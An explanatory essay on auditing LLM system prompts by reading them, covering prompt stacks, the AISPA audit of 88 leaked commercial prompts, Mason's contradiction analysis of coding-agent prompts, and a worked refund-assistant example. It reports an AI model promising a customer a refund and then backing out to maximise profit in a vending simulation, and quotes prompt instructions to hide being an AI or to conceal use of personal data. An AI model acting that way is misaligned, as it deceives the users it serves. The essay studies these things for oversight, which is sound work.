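# Can People Verify the Intent of an LLM System Prompt by Reading It?

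## What is a system prompt, and what would it mean to verify its intent by reading?

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or deployer gives a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, before any user writes to it. The instructions apply throughout the conversation, and users normally don't see them. They are mostly ordinary prose, and they turn a general-purpose model into a particular product, such as a tutor, a coding assistant or a shop's help desk. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) calls this text the standing instruction layer, which sets an assistant's identity, its tools, its output format and the cases in which it should refuse a request or pass it on.

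Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, give the example of a system prompt that tells a model to avoid content about real public figures. A model that gives this instruction priority will refuse a user's request for a homework essay on Taylor Swift. The model receives both the instruction and the request as text, and ranks one above the other because it was trained to. The software around the model also has to resend the system prompt with every request, as *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) explains in describing Ark, a research prototype that writes code and has a 33-line system prompt.

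Almost anyone, including a lawyer, a civil servant or a worried parent, can read a 33-line system prompt in English and form a view of it without access to the model or a computing budget. Hardly anyone can learn much from a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine its output. Reading prompts therefore looks like a cheap form of oversight. Neumann and colleagues attribute policymakers' interest in prompts to this legibility, and note that governing by prompt relies on two assumptions: that the text reveals what a system is meant to do, and that the system will then do it.

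### The prompt stack

A deployed model usually gets its instructions from more than one author. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come only from OpenAI, and nobody can override them. System-level rules come next, which OpenAI can vary between products, followed by instructions from developers who build on its models and then those from users. Guidelines rank last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The model also reads web pages, quoted text and tool results, but these have no authority by default.

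People commonly use "system prompt" for two kinds of text that OpenAI names separately. In OpenAI's scheme, only OpenAI writes "system messages", and a shop that builds a help desk on an OpenAI model writes a "developer message". The wider sense is more useful to an auditor because the shop's own rules will be in its developer message.

The prompt stack is all the text that reaches the model: the provider's instructions, the deployer's instructions, tool descriptions, any saved memory and the user's own words. Neumann and colleagues point out that the people who write these layers do not fully see one another's work. OpenAI states that developers may not know that a system message exists or what it contains, and that users may not know about system or developer messages. Tool descriptions are easy to forget. A system or developer message lists each tool and describes what it does, so the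 prompt for a model that can issue refunds includes a passage about refunds that the author of the main prompt may not have written.

Some products have no single system prompt. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes one called Hermes that assembles its prompt at the start of each session from stable, contextual and volatile parts. Hermes includes or omits about fifteen blocks of guidance depending on the model family, so two people could each read a complete Hermes prompt and see different rules. For example, prompts for GPT, Gemini and some other models include blocks that press the model to use its tools, but prompts for Claude never do.

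### Four questions inside "intent"

Someone who wants to verify the intent of a system prompt may be asking any of these:

- What does the author want, and why? This is the purpose, which the prompt may or may not contain.
- What do the words ask for, in their ordinary sense? This is the stated intent.
- How does the model take those words?
- What does the system then do?

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) made an earlier version of this distinction. It separated the ideal specification (what a designer wants), the design specification (what the designer writes into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). These terms were meant for systems that learn by maximising a mathematical score. For example, a designer who wants a robot to move a mug without breaking anything writes a formula that penalises slowness and wrong placement, and gets whatever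 behaviour scores well. The list above has an extra question because a system prompt is prose, which a model has to interpret before acting on it.

A system prompt can state clearly what the model should do without revealing why. The prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 contains a long, clear new passage against reproducing song lyrics, even single choruses, with an exception for songs and poems first published before 1929. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, doubted that the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken within days of it that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics in its training data. He is probably right, but his evidence came from the news and not from the prompt. A reader who had missed the lawsuit might have attributed the rule to respect for songwriters,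 and the two purposes call for different responses when a user claims to have the songwriter's permission. Willison (2025), in the earlier *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compared such rules to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did something stupid. Reading rules this way is good for generating guesses about their purpose, but confirming a guess requires the prompt's author or another document.

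OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives a clear example of the gap between stated intent and the model's reading, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. A less clear case is a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine for a simulated year. The simulation was meant to test whether an AI system can manage a business over a long period, but neither press account includes that purpose in the instruction. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the instruction was to maximise the bank balance at the end of the year. Claude agreed to refund a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then backed out. It finished with $8,017, well ahead of the two rival models.

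Most people who tell a manager to maximise the balance assume that he will pay the refunds he promises. If the instruction was only to maximise the balance, the model took it more literally than an ordinary reader would. But BusinessDay reports a different wording, in which the model was told to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the balance. If the prompt included those words, the model's reading was less strange, and the problem was the gap between what the researchers wrote and what they would have accepted. Because the diagnosis depends on those four words, a paraphrase is a poor basis for auditing the prompt.

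A model can also understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out. OpenAI calls this an execution error and gives a wrong medication dose as an example. The model is also only part of the system. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the other layers that affect what users experience. It can be hard to tell from outside where a failure occurred. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a customer-service chatbot that invented a refund policy, after which a tribunal found that the company had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. They think explicit guidance in the prompt could have reduced the harm, but acknowledge that such failures may have several causes. The customer could not know whether the company had left its policy out of the instructions, had worded it in a way the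 chatbot misread, or had done everything properly and the chatbot had still failed.

### Reading the text or watching the system

A static audit examines only the prompt's text, without running the model. A behavioural audit examines what the system does, using tests or records of real use. Most of what people in the field call auditing is at least partly behavioural. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes third-party auditors who test, evaluate and monitor AI systems, verify claims about them and check their compliance with regulations, and it discusses how much access, data and computing power they need. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that auditing should continue after release, because a benchmark score gives a limited view of how a system behaves with real users.

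A static audit consists of reading the prompt's text. In AISPA, a static audit scheme that Lin and colleagues propose, auditors go through a prompt segment by segment and mark instructions as protective of users (+1) or problematic (−1) under eight headings, which range from honesty about being an AI to fairness. One real product's prompt contained the line "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." An auditor can object to that line without sending the product a message, but finding out whether the model obeys it requires a behavioural audit.

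The most likely static auditor is a colleague who reviews a change before it goes live. These reviews are needed often, because anyone with access can change a prompt by editing text. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) shows that xAI added and removed instructions for its Grok chatbot several times within one week of July 2025. A colleague has the advantage of being able to ask what a phrase means, but someone who already knows the company's habits will also fill in what the prompt leaves out without noticing that it is missing.

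An outside auditor has criteria to check a prompt against but lacks background knowledge of it. Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their prompts in confidence before deployment, and receive a certificate if the prompt passes or a list of repairs if it fails. A regulator wants to know whether a product complies with some rule, and sees what the company chooses or has to file. Users have perhaps the plainest interest, which is whose side the assistant is on, but they usually have the least to read because they cannot inspect the layers above their own. There are exceptions, such as Anthropic's *System prompts* pages, which contain one version of the core prompt for Claude's consumer apps. Willison, reading as an ordinary user, compares each release line by line with the one before it.

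These readers have different knowledge, but in a static audit they are all in the same position on the four questions. They can read the stated intent, but they can only infer the purpose and predict the rest.

### The refund assistant

Suppose that an online shop deploys an assistant to deal with refunds, and that the shop's entire system prompt is this:

"Approve reasonable refund requests quickly, escalate large ones, and make sure the customer is genuine."

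The sentence is invented, but a sensible manager might write something like it in a hurry, and a new employee would probably cope with it.

| Words in the prompt | What a reader learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve … refund requests" | The assistant may grant some refunds on its own | Whether it may also refuse them, and whether its approval moves money |
| "reasonable" | Not every request should succeed | The standard: the shop's returns policy, consumer law or the model's own sense of fairness |
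| "quickly" | The author cares about speed | Whether speed outranks checking |
| "escalate large ones" | Size matters, and somebody stands above the assistant | The sum, the person, and whether five small requests make a large one |
| "make sure the customer is genuine" | The author has some kind of fraud in mind | Whether "genuine" describes the account holder, the complaint or a human being as opposed to a bot, and what would prove it |

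A reader therefore learns that the prompt gives the assistant real authority, limits that authority, and reflects concern about both delay and deception. It contains no instruction to stall customers or talk them out of their rights. The remaining questions are cases of underspecification, where a prompt leaves open something its author cares about and the model fills the gap.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) observes that people leave things open either deliberately or without having considered them. The manager may have chosen "reasonable" so that the assistant could be generous to a customer whose parcel arrived a day after the returns window closed. Or the manager may never have considered that the assistant does not know the returns window. The word is the same in both cases, but it is a mistake only in the second.

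Numbers make vague instructions easier to check, up to a point. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes a prompt from a real trial, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to stock a small office vending machine with "popular products" and not to place orders "excessively larger" than its capacity. "Popular" is as open as "reasonable". "Excessively larger" is also vague, but the prompt puts the inventory at about 30 of each product, so an order for 500 would clearly break the instruction. The refund prompt has no figure for judging what counts as "large".

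An employee who found these gaps would ask someone about them. *Intent Formalization* (2026) makes this contrast for programming, where a human developer resolves an ambiguous request through conversation and knowledge of the field, while an LLM relies on patterns in its training data. According to *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026), the model picks plausible defaults for whatever the prompt leaves unsaid, and these are often reasonable, but they are the model's choices rather than those of the prompt's writer.

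For example, a customer asks for a £240 refund on a coat she bought eight weeks ago because the zip has broken, and her email address does not match the order. The manager wants to pay promptly for faulty goods and to stop a run of thefts from hijacked accounts. The stated intent covers neither faults nor hijacked accounts, and a careful reader could argue either way about whether £240 is "large". The model might interpret "large" as thousands of pounds and "genuine" as sounding sincere, and so approve the refund. The shop's payment software, which has a £200 limit, then blocks the transfer and sends the case to a member of staff. This is the result the manager wanted, but nobody could have predicted it from the prompt, which never mentions the limit.

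## What can reviewers find by reading a prompt?

The refund assistant's prompt is one sentence long, yet it took a table to list what it leaves open. Commercial prompts are much longer. in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026), a Greek news article that draws on the Washington Post, describes prompts that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, extracted from the most popular chatbots. They ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words. At 240 words a minute, reading the longest one once would take nearly two hours, without stopping to think.

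Two 2026 studies show what careful readers find in texts of this size. Lin and colleagues applied AISPA, the audit scheme described above, to 88 commercial products, looking for instructions that protect users or work against them. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, looked for conflicting instructions, mainly in the prompt of one coding assistant. Neither study tested how the products behave. Their findings come from reading the text, which both did with help from language models.

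### Looking for instructions that work against users

An AISPA audit labels spans, which are continuous stretches of the prompt that each convey one instruction. Most spans are single sentences, but auditors merge neighbouring sentences that express the same intent. Because each label is attached to specific words, a developer who receives a complaint knows which passage to fix, and a second auditor can read the same passage and dispute the label.

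Auditors don't assess spans that define the product's essential function. Lin and colleagues call these spans core logic. To identify them, auditors ask whether the product would still basically work without the instruction. For example, an instruction to store user preferences with a memory tool is core logic, so auditors leave it out. If the same sentence also forbids storing sensitive information, they assess that clause, because the product would work without it.

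They sort the remaining spans under the eight headings. Lin and colleagues connect each heading to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A span can fall under several headings, and each span-heading pair is one entry in the data. The table paraphrases real instructions from the prompts in the study.

| Heading | Protective (+1) | Problematic (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity transparency | Never imply having a body or human experience | Never admit to being an AI |
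| Truthfulness | Never lie or make things up | Skip a command that makes no sense, and don't tell the user |
| Privacy | Warn users that others will see shared data | Use personal information in answers and hide the fact |
| Tool and action safety | Never suggest harmful commands | Assume that a command worked even if the expected output is missing |
| User agency | Do what the user asked and nothing more | Steer the conversation somewhere new without being asked |
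| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules above user requests | Enforce no additional content policies |
| Harm prevention | Respond to a user's distress before anything else | Refuse emotional topics and offer no support |
| Fairness and neutrality | Stay polite and neutral in any tone | Feel free to say anything, even if it is offensive |

The audit has three rounds. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 goes through each prompt eight times, once for each heading, and proposes spans with a provisional label and a reason. It is told to include anything that might be relevant, because people will filter the results. Trained annotators then reject proposals that the text doesn't support and add spans that the model missed. Finally, three experts meet to settle the labels, keeping a problematic label only if all three agree. Lin and colleagues chose this threshold because a false accusation could damage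 a product's reputation, while a missed protective instruction matters less. The count of problematic instructions is therefore conservative.

The final data contain 2,420 entries from 1,818 spans. Of these, 2,346 are protective and 74 (about 3%) are problematic. The problematic entries come from 34 of the 88 products (38.6%). All but one product have at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (23.9%) have one under every heading, and 14 of those 21 are general-purpose chatbots. More than 90% of the products have protective instructions on truthfulness and on user agency, while only about 60% have any on privacy or on unsafe requests.

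User agency is also the heading under which the most products (18.2%) have a problematic instruction, followed by truthfulness at 14.8%. Lin and colleagues trace this to coding assistants and autonomous agents whose prompts instruct the model to carry out planned actions without asking the user first. Companies differ widely. Anthropic's products average 62.3 protective entries and 0.1 problematic ones. Venice is the only company whose products average more problematic entries (3.0) than protective ones (2.0).

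These averages favour long prompts. Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, and the average number of protective entries rose from 15.0 to 38.4. Developers may be paying more attention to user protection, as Lin and colleagues infer from this rise, but the number of protective entries per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to under 1.3 over the same period, so the rest of the text grew faster. The averages also give every entry the same weight, so a line that gives the assistant's name and maker counts as much as one on how to respond to somebody in distress.

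The trend in problematic instructions is even less reliable. The share of products with at least one such instruction was 67% in the first quarter of 2025, 19% in the third and 29% in the fourth. But each period contains different products, about 17 on average, so two more products with such instructions would be enough to produce the fourth-quarter rise. Following one product line gives a fairer comparison. xAI's Grok prompt had six problematic entries at Grok-2, none at Grok-4 and two at Grok-4.2.

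The study's abstract and conclusion refer to 3,249 instructions, but its results section has 2,420 entries, and the current version of the paper doesn't explain the difference. Adding the 44 entries that the experts set aside as borderline brings the total only to 2,464. The larger number may come from an earlier draft or from a count made before the experts' review, but this is a guess. The results section's figures are safer to cite because the percentages in the abstract agree with them.

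### Clear cases and grey cases

One product's prompt contains the order "You must never share that a user's information is being accessed and used", and instructs the model to work the information into its answers subtly and without explanation. The experts labelled this as problematic under privacy, and it seems hard to defend. The developer may have thought that constant notices would be tedious, or may have wanted the assistant to seem unusually perceptive, but either way the model is instructed to hide from users that the product is using their personal data.

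The experts also classed 29 spans from 15 products as risky but not plainly wrong. One begins, "Never end or suggest ending the conversation." Lin and colleagues discuss it alongside a prompt that presents the assistant as a friend and a good listener, and they worry that such lines encourage emotional dependency. The worry is reasonable, especially if the company makes more money when people stay longer. But a developer might write the same sentence because an earlier version kept ending conversations while people were in the middle of a story. An auditor can't tell from this sentence alone whether it is a manipulative attempt to keep lonely people talking or a clumsy fix to stop the assistant from interrupting.

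Another borderline instruction is to let users override the model's default behaviour at any time. Its author may have wanted to respect users' choices or to offer them a disguised way around the safeguards. Besides the purpose, an auditor would want to know who the users are and which limits the model would keep regardless. The remaining borderline spans include instructions to imitate a human as closely as possible and instructions that loosen limits on political or sexual content.

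Some passages that the experts labelled problematic are similar to ones they labelled grey. They labelled a passage problematic in which the assistant "cleverly" steers the conversation in a new direction and never closes it with an answer, but they considered a similar instruction never to end the conversation grey. The word "cleverly" may be the reason, because it suggests that the author didn't want users to notice. The experts also labelled one instruction problematic for lifting restrictions on dark or violent sexual fiction, but labelled another grey that lifts all restrictions on adult sexual content and offensive content. The problematic one also tells the model to enforce no additional content policies, which might explain the difference, but a different panel could easily have swapped these two labels.

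Reviewers can separate the cases by asking whether an instruction would be objectionable whatever purpose its author plausibly had. The order to refuse emotional topics and offer no support probably had a respectable purpose, such as keeping office software from acting as a therapist. It is still a clear case, because a user in crisis would get no help, not even a suggestion of where to find it. An instruction never to end a conversation doesn't meet this standard, and closer reading won't change that. Lin and colleagues couldn't ask developers about the purpose of the leaked prompts they studied, but the certification procedure they propose might let an auditor do so.

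### How far to trust the AISPA figures

The main evidence that different people would apply the labels in the same way is a calibration exercise in which the six annotators each labelled the same 20 randomly chosen spans. Their pairwise agreement was 0.933. If that figure is simple percentage agreement, 280 of the 300 comparisons (15 pairs of annotators on 20 spans) matched.

That figure is high, but it comes from a very small sample and is little evidence about the labels that matter most. If the sample resembled the final data, in which about 3% of entries are problematic, the 20 spans would on average have included fewer than one problematic instruction. The annotators may well agree that "never lie" protects users, but 20 random spans can hardly test whether they would agree that an instruction is problematic. After the exercise, each annotator worked alone on a share of the prompts.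 The experts decided together in a meeting, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than three people reaching the same verdict separately.

The first round used Claude Opus 4.6, which is made by Anthropic, the company that did best in the audit. This is not evidence of bias, and people screened everything the model proposed. But they were more likely to notice a bad proposal than a missing one, so repeating the first round with another company's model would be worthwhile.

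Excluding core logic can leave important instructions unassessed. In the refund assistant's prompt, approving refunds and escalating large ones are the product's essential function. An AISPA auditor would set those instructions aside and perhaps assess the clause about genuine customers. The auditor would not label the vague word "reasonable", even though a customer's refund depends on how it is interpreted. Lin and colleagues exclude such instructions because they regard them as product design rather than matters of ethics or safety, but a product's design can itself be the ethical problem. If a companion app's essential function is to keep people talking, an instruction to keep them talking is arguably core logic. The experts didn't treat the conversation example that way, but their definition would have allowed it.

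The prompts come from six public collections of leaked or published texts. Lin and colleagues asked the collections' maintainers how they check authenticity, and the maintainers described extracting a prompt several times in separate sessions to see whether they get the same text. Lin and colleagues also looked for copies in other collections. They found a second copy of the same product's prompt for 50 of the 88, and in 22 of those cases the two copies overlapped by more than 70%. A low overlap often has a harmless explanation, such as different dates. For Claude Opus 4.6, one copy has 102,000 characters and another has 237,000, because the longer copy includes the full tool descriptions. The percentages describe prompts that people managed to obtain, and products with better-protected prompts may differ.

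Because nobody ran the products, a protective instruction counts even if the model ignores it. Reviewers can also underestimate a product's protections. Developers build these products on models already trained to refuse many unsafe requests, and some may have left out instructions on such requests for that reason. Lin and colleagues call the frequent absence of these instructions a genuine gap in defensive design, but the prompt alone doesn't show whether the gap puts anyone at risk.

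### Looking for contradictions

AISPA auditors label one span at a time, so they can miss how two instructions interact. Mason found that the prompts of three coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, all tell the model both to persist until a task is finished and to ask before acting when the task is ambiguous. An AISPA audit could label asking first as protective and acting without confirmation as problematic, but the tally would not show that the two instructions conflict.

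Mason published *Arbiter* in March 2026 and a corrected version in October 2026. Its most detailed part covers one version of the Claude Code prompt. Mason divided the text into 56 blocks, used five formal rules to look for conflicts between them, and labelled 21 conflicts by hand. They are of four types:

| Type of conflict | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | One block requires a to-do tool and another forbids it |
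| Overlapping scope | 13 | A rule against emoji appears under tone and again in the description of an editing tool |
| Unclear priority | 2 | The security policy appears twice |
| Implicit dependency | 2 | The restrictions for saving changes bear on the general policy for running commands |

Mason rated four of the conflicts as critical, three as major and 14 as minor. Most of the minor ones are rules that appear in more than one place, such as the rule that the model must read a file before editing it. These duplicates are harmless as long as the copies agree, but they can become contradictions if somebody edits one copy without knowing about the other. Once found, duplicates are easy to confirm because the reader doesn't need to guess what the author wanted.

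All four critical conflicts concern TodoWrite, a tool the model uses to keep a list of its tasks. One block of the prompt requires the model to always use TodoWrite, and another reinforces this. But the tool is forbidden in the instructions for making a commit, which saves a set of changes to a project's history, and in those for creating a pull request, which proposes changes for others to accept.

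Suppose a user asks Claude Code to commit her changes. The general rule requires the model to write a to-do list, but the rule for commits forbids it, so the model can't follow both.

A human reader would probably resolve this conflict quickly by applying the legal principle that a specific rule overrides a general one, and conclude that the author meant "always, except during commits and pull requests". But the prompt doesn't state that exception, and the repetition of the general rule suggests that somebody wanted no exceptions. Mason thinks the text reads as if separate teams added features to a shared document without testing them together. That is plausible, but it is an inference about the company from the state of its prompt.

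The critical conflicts all express one disagreement. Two blocks require the tool and two forbid it, which makes four contradictory pairs, but a developer could remove them all by adding an exception to the general rule and its reinforcement. The severity rating is also debatable. Mason defines a critical conflict as one whose structure guarantees incorrect behaviour, but also writes that the model picks one of the instructions and that the system works most of the time. These statements are compatible only if "incorrect" means disobeying one of the two instructions. A static audit can't show whether a user would ever notice, because it doesn't test the model's behaviour.

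Mason lists 20 of the 21 conflicts as detectable from the text alone. The exception is the conflict between the instruction to be concise and the overhead of the to-do tool, because a reader can't tell from the prompt how much the tool adds to a response. Elsewhere, Mason names a different exception, involving the tool restrictions in plan mode, where the assistant plans its work before doing it. The October 2026 correction did not remove this inconsistency.

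The 95% figure shows that the text contains enough information to establish 20 of the 21 conflicts once someone has pointed to the right two passages. It doesn't show that readers can find 95% of the conflicts in a prompt. Mason compiled the list by examining the text, so conflicts that only appear when the system runs had little chance of getting onto it, and nobody has counted how many it missed.

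### The work of comparing every rule with every other

The hard part for a person is finding the two passages that conflict. Fifty-six blocks make 56 × 55 ÷ 2 = 1,540 pairs, and comparing them all at one minute per pair would take a reviewer almost 26 hours. Adding one more block would add 56 pairs. Some conflicts may also depend on three blocks together, and 56 blocks make 27,720 combinations of three.

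A programmer who knows the product would skip pairs of rules that are clearly unrelated, such as one about web searches and one about emoji. But it is difficult to know which pairs are safe to skip. The TodoWrite conflict is between a general instruction to keep a to-do list and a procedure for saving changes, which look like separate subjects. To notice the conflict, someone reading the prompt from top to bottom has to remember the first when they reach the second, perhaps several thousand words later.

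The work of checking that a prompt's instructions agree grows faster than the prompt's length. If a prompt doubles in length and its number of blocks doubles too, reading it once takes twice as long, but the number of pairs of blocks to compare roughly quadruples. The growth in protective instructions that Lin and colleagues welcome therefore also makes prompts harder to check for conflicts.

One careful reading of Claude Code's prompt would cover the standing rules for everyone on the same version. Mason recorded 49 sessions in March 2026 and found that the prompt's structure did not change within a version. Only the section on the user's environment varied, with details such as the date and the working directory. A single reading would not be enough for Hermes, whose guidance depends on the model.

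New versions can change a great deal, though. The prompt in which Mason labelled the 21 conflicts had no sections. A later version had 12, which makes it easier to navigate, and a new part on memory took up a quarter of the text. The developers had also moved some tool definitions out of the prompt and into a separate part of the request to the model. At least nine of the 21 conflicts are between a general rule and the description of a particular tool, so a reviewer who received only the main text of the newer version could miss such a conflict because they would see only one side of it.

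### The 152 findings that models produced

Mason also asked language models to look for problems without giving them a fixed list of rules. They produced 152 findings, separate from the 21 hand-labelled conflicts: 116 for Claude Code, 15 for Codex CLI and 21 for Gemini CLI. Mason lists human review among the safeguards against invented findings, but the paper doesn't record a human verdict on each one, so the findings are best treated as leads.

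The instructions to the models support this caution. Mason told the first model to read the prompt and note whatever it found interesting, and deliberately left "interesting" vague. Each later model received the earlier findings and had to look for something new. A model could rate a finding anywhere from "curious", meaning only that it had noticed a pattern, to "alarming". A list made this way will contain real faults, harmless oddities and perhaps some inventions, and the total of 152 doesn't show how many there are of each.

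Mason draws the stronger conclusion that different models find different kinds of problems. Kimi K2.5 produced almost all the findings about cost and resource use, while Claude Opus 4.6 concentrated on structural contradictions. The models may well have different habits, but each model in the later passes was told not to repeat earlier findings, so a lack of overlap was partly built into the experiment. This also weakens the argument that one model is unlikely to independently confirm a problem that another has invented, because models that have to avoid each other's findings have little opportunity to confirm them. A better test would give every model a fresh copy of the prompt without any earlier findings.

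Readers can't rank the three products by their totals either, because some searches ran for more passes than others, and more passes produced more findings. Mason's rule was to stop once three models in a row voted against another pass. The search of the Claude Code prompt followed that rule and ended after ten passes. The other two searches ended after a single vote against continuing, with two passes for Codex CLI and three for Gemini CLI. Mason also assembled the Gemini CLI prompt from source code with every optional feature switched on, so some of its conflicts may involve combinations of features that few users have.

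*Arbiter* also links a prompt's structure to the kind of fault it contains. Mason describes Claude Code's prompt as a monolith with contradictions between its parts, Gemini CLI's as modular with faults where the modules join, and Codex CLI's as flat, which makes it more consistent but less capable. The pattern will probably make sense to software developers, but the sample has only one prompt of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of structure from that of the company that wrote the prompt. Mason accepts that three examples don't establish a general law.

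One of the model-generated findings was that Gemini CLI, when compressing a long conversation, would delete preferences that users had asked it to save. This finding has some support from outside the study, because Google had already filed and patched a related issue, although according to Mason the patch dealt with a symptom and left the underlying fault in place. The finding is good evidence that examining a prompt and its tool definitions can uncover a fault that affects users.

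Another finding shows that a correct reading can still mislead. Claude Code has a tool for starting helper agents, and the prompt gives those helpers access to every tool, including the one for starting more helpers. Taken alone, the prompt would allow an endless chain of agents. Mason notes that this is a known design choice and that other mechanisms limit the chain's length, but the prompt doesn't mention them. The refund assistant's £200 payment limit works in much the same way.

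The whole search cost about $0.27, not counting one pass that Mason made through a subscription. Mason compares this favourably with the price of a human security audit, and it is a cheap way to generate leads. Checking all 152 findings would take more than 12 hours if a reviewer spent five minutes on each. That is still far less time than comparing every pair of blocks in three prompts by hand, so it is probably sensible to have a model propose findings and a person judge them, provided that someone records the decisions.

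### Missing rules and missing reasons

Reading works best for finding faults in what the prompt says, such as an order to conceal something, two rules that contradict each other, or a repeated rule. A missing instruction is much harder to find because there is no text to point to. AISPA's own procedure has this problem. Its first-round instructions tell the model to consider notable omissions, but they also require every finding to be an exact copy of words in the prompt, and an omission has no words to copy.

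Lin and colleagues find some omissions by checking which of eight headings a prompt covers. They found that 67 of the 88 products lack a protective instruction under at least one heading. The headings give reviewers a list of what to expect, so a reviewer using them would see that the refund assistant's prompt contains nothing about privacy. Someone who knows the shop would have to notice that the prompt also leaves out the length of the returns window, because a general list for AI products wouldn't include returns. Mason's method would miss this omission too, since it looks for conflicts between two passages and the prompt has no passage about the window.

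Prompts often leave out the author's reasons as well, as with Anthropic's rule against song lyrics. in.gr quotes an instruction in the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. From the wording alone, the rule could be a joke, a precaution against insults or a response to a complaint. According to in.gr, OpenAI apparently added it after users noticed that ChatGPT had developed an unexplained habit of bringing up goblins.

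Knowing why the rule was added changes how a reviewer would treat it. If it guards against insults, it should stay in the prompt permanently, but if it corrects one model's odd habit, it can be removed when the next model doesn't have that habit. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule's purpose will probably leave it in, which may be one reason prompts keep growing. Each unexplained rule that stays is another that reviewers have to compare with all the rest.

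An author who expects an audit can word a prompt to mislead reviewers. Many of the 74 problematic instructions that Lin and colleagues found were in leaked prompts, whose authors presumably expected nobody outside the company to read them. If audits became routine, developers might remove such instructions, which would benefit users, or they might just word them less bluntly. An auditor who saw fewer problematic instructions would have trouble telling which had happened.

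## What does a reader gain when assumptions and preconditions are written out?

When a prompt is missing a rule, there is no text for a reviewer to object to. But if the author writes down the conditions under which each rule applies, a reviewer can list the combinations of those conditions and look for ones that no rule covers. This method comes from programming, where people have written down such conditions since the 1960s.

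### From programs to prompts

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) starts from the claim that, in principle, a person can work out everything a program will do from its text by deduction alone. Nobody could claim this about a system prompt. To make such deductions, Hoare attached two statements to a piece of program. The precondition must be true before the program runs, and the postcondition is true when it finishes. The usual notation today is {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before the command C runs, Q will be true when it finishes.

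Hoare's worked example divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction. To divide 17 by 5, the program starts with a remainder of 17 and a quotient of 0. It then repeatedly subtracts 5 from the remainder and adds 1 to the quotient until the remainder is below 5. The remainder goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while the quotient goes from 0 to 3. At every stage, the remainder plus five times the quotient equals 17. Programmers call a statement that stays true throughout the process an invariant.

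Hoare's theorem about the division program covers only runs that finish. It is still true when the divisor is zero, even though the program then subtracts zero forever.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, used preconditions and postconditions to divide responsibility between parts of a program. He compares them to a contract with a Paris courier. The customer must hand over a parcel of no more than 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. The courier owes nothing to a customer who brings a 6 kg parcel, but can't add requirements for one who has met the terms. A failed precondition is the fault of whoever asked for the work, and a failed postcondition is the fault of whoever did it.

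This division of blame doesn't fit a refund assistant well. Customers have not agreed to the prompt's terms, and some of them will lie. The assistant will receive requests that fail its conditions and must still answer them. Meyer advises programmers to handle the awkward cases they expect with ordinary instructions, not with preconditions that rule them out. A prompt therefore needs instructions for when a condition fails. It also depends on assumptions, which its author takes for granted and doesn't tell the assistant to check.

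| Element | What it records | Example for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | What must hold before a rule applies | The order is less than 30 days old |
| Postcondition | What must be true once the assistant has acted | The order record shows the refund |
| Invariant | What must stay true throughout | Refunds on an order never exceed its price |
| Assumption | What the author takes to be true of the setting | Customers log in before they reach the chat |
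| Exception | When a rule gives way | Faulty goods have no time limit |
| Priority | Which rule wins in a conflict | Checking comes before speed |
| Reason | Why the author wants the rule | Most fraud losses come from large refunds |

### Eight kinds of refund request

Suppose the manager replaces the shop's one-sentence prompt with three rules:

- For a verified order delivered within the past 30 days, pay refunds of up to £100.
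- For a verified order, escalate refunds over £100 to a member of staff.
- For an unverified order, ask for proof of purchase and do not pay.

The rules use three true-or-false conditions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations.

| Verified? | Delivered within 30 days? | £100 or less? | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Pay |
| Yes | Yes | No | Escalate |
| Yes | No | Yes | None |
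| Yes | No | No | Escalate |
| No | Yes | Yes | Ask for proof, do not pay |
| No | Yes | No | Ask for proof, do not pay |
| No | No | Yes | Ask for proof, do not pay |
| No | No | No | Ask for proof, do not pay |

Seven combinations have exactly one instruction each, so no two rules directly contradict each other. The remaining combination, a verified request for a small sum that arrives after the 30 days, has no instruction. A reader can find this gap by hand in a few minutes.

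The rules leave a gap for the late request, which a model could reasonably refuse, pay or pass to staff. Some readers may think the assistant should refuse, since the payment rule lists what a payment requires and the late request doesn't meet the list. People do often list requirements to mean that anything else should be refused. But the manager also wrote "do not pay" for unverified orders, which would be unnecessary if failing the payment rule already meant refusal.

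The rules do settle the earlier case of the customer who wanted a £240 refund for a coat with a broken zip. Her email address doesn't match the order, so the assistant asks for proof. If she provides it, her request goes to staff because of the amount. If the coat had cost £80, though, her verified request, made eight weeks after the purchase, would fall into the gap, even though the manager wants to refund faulty goods promptly.

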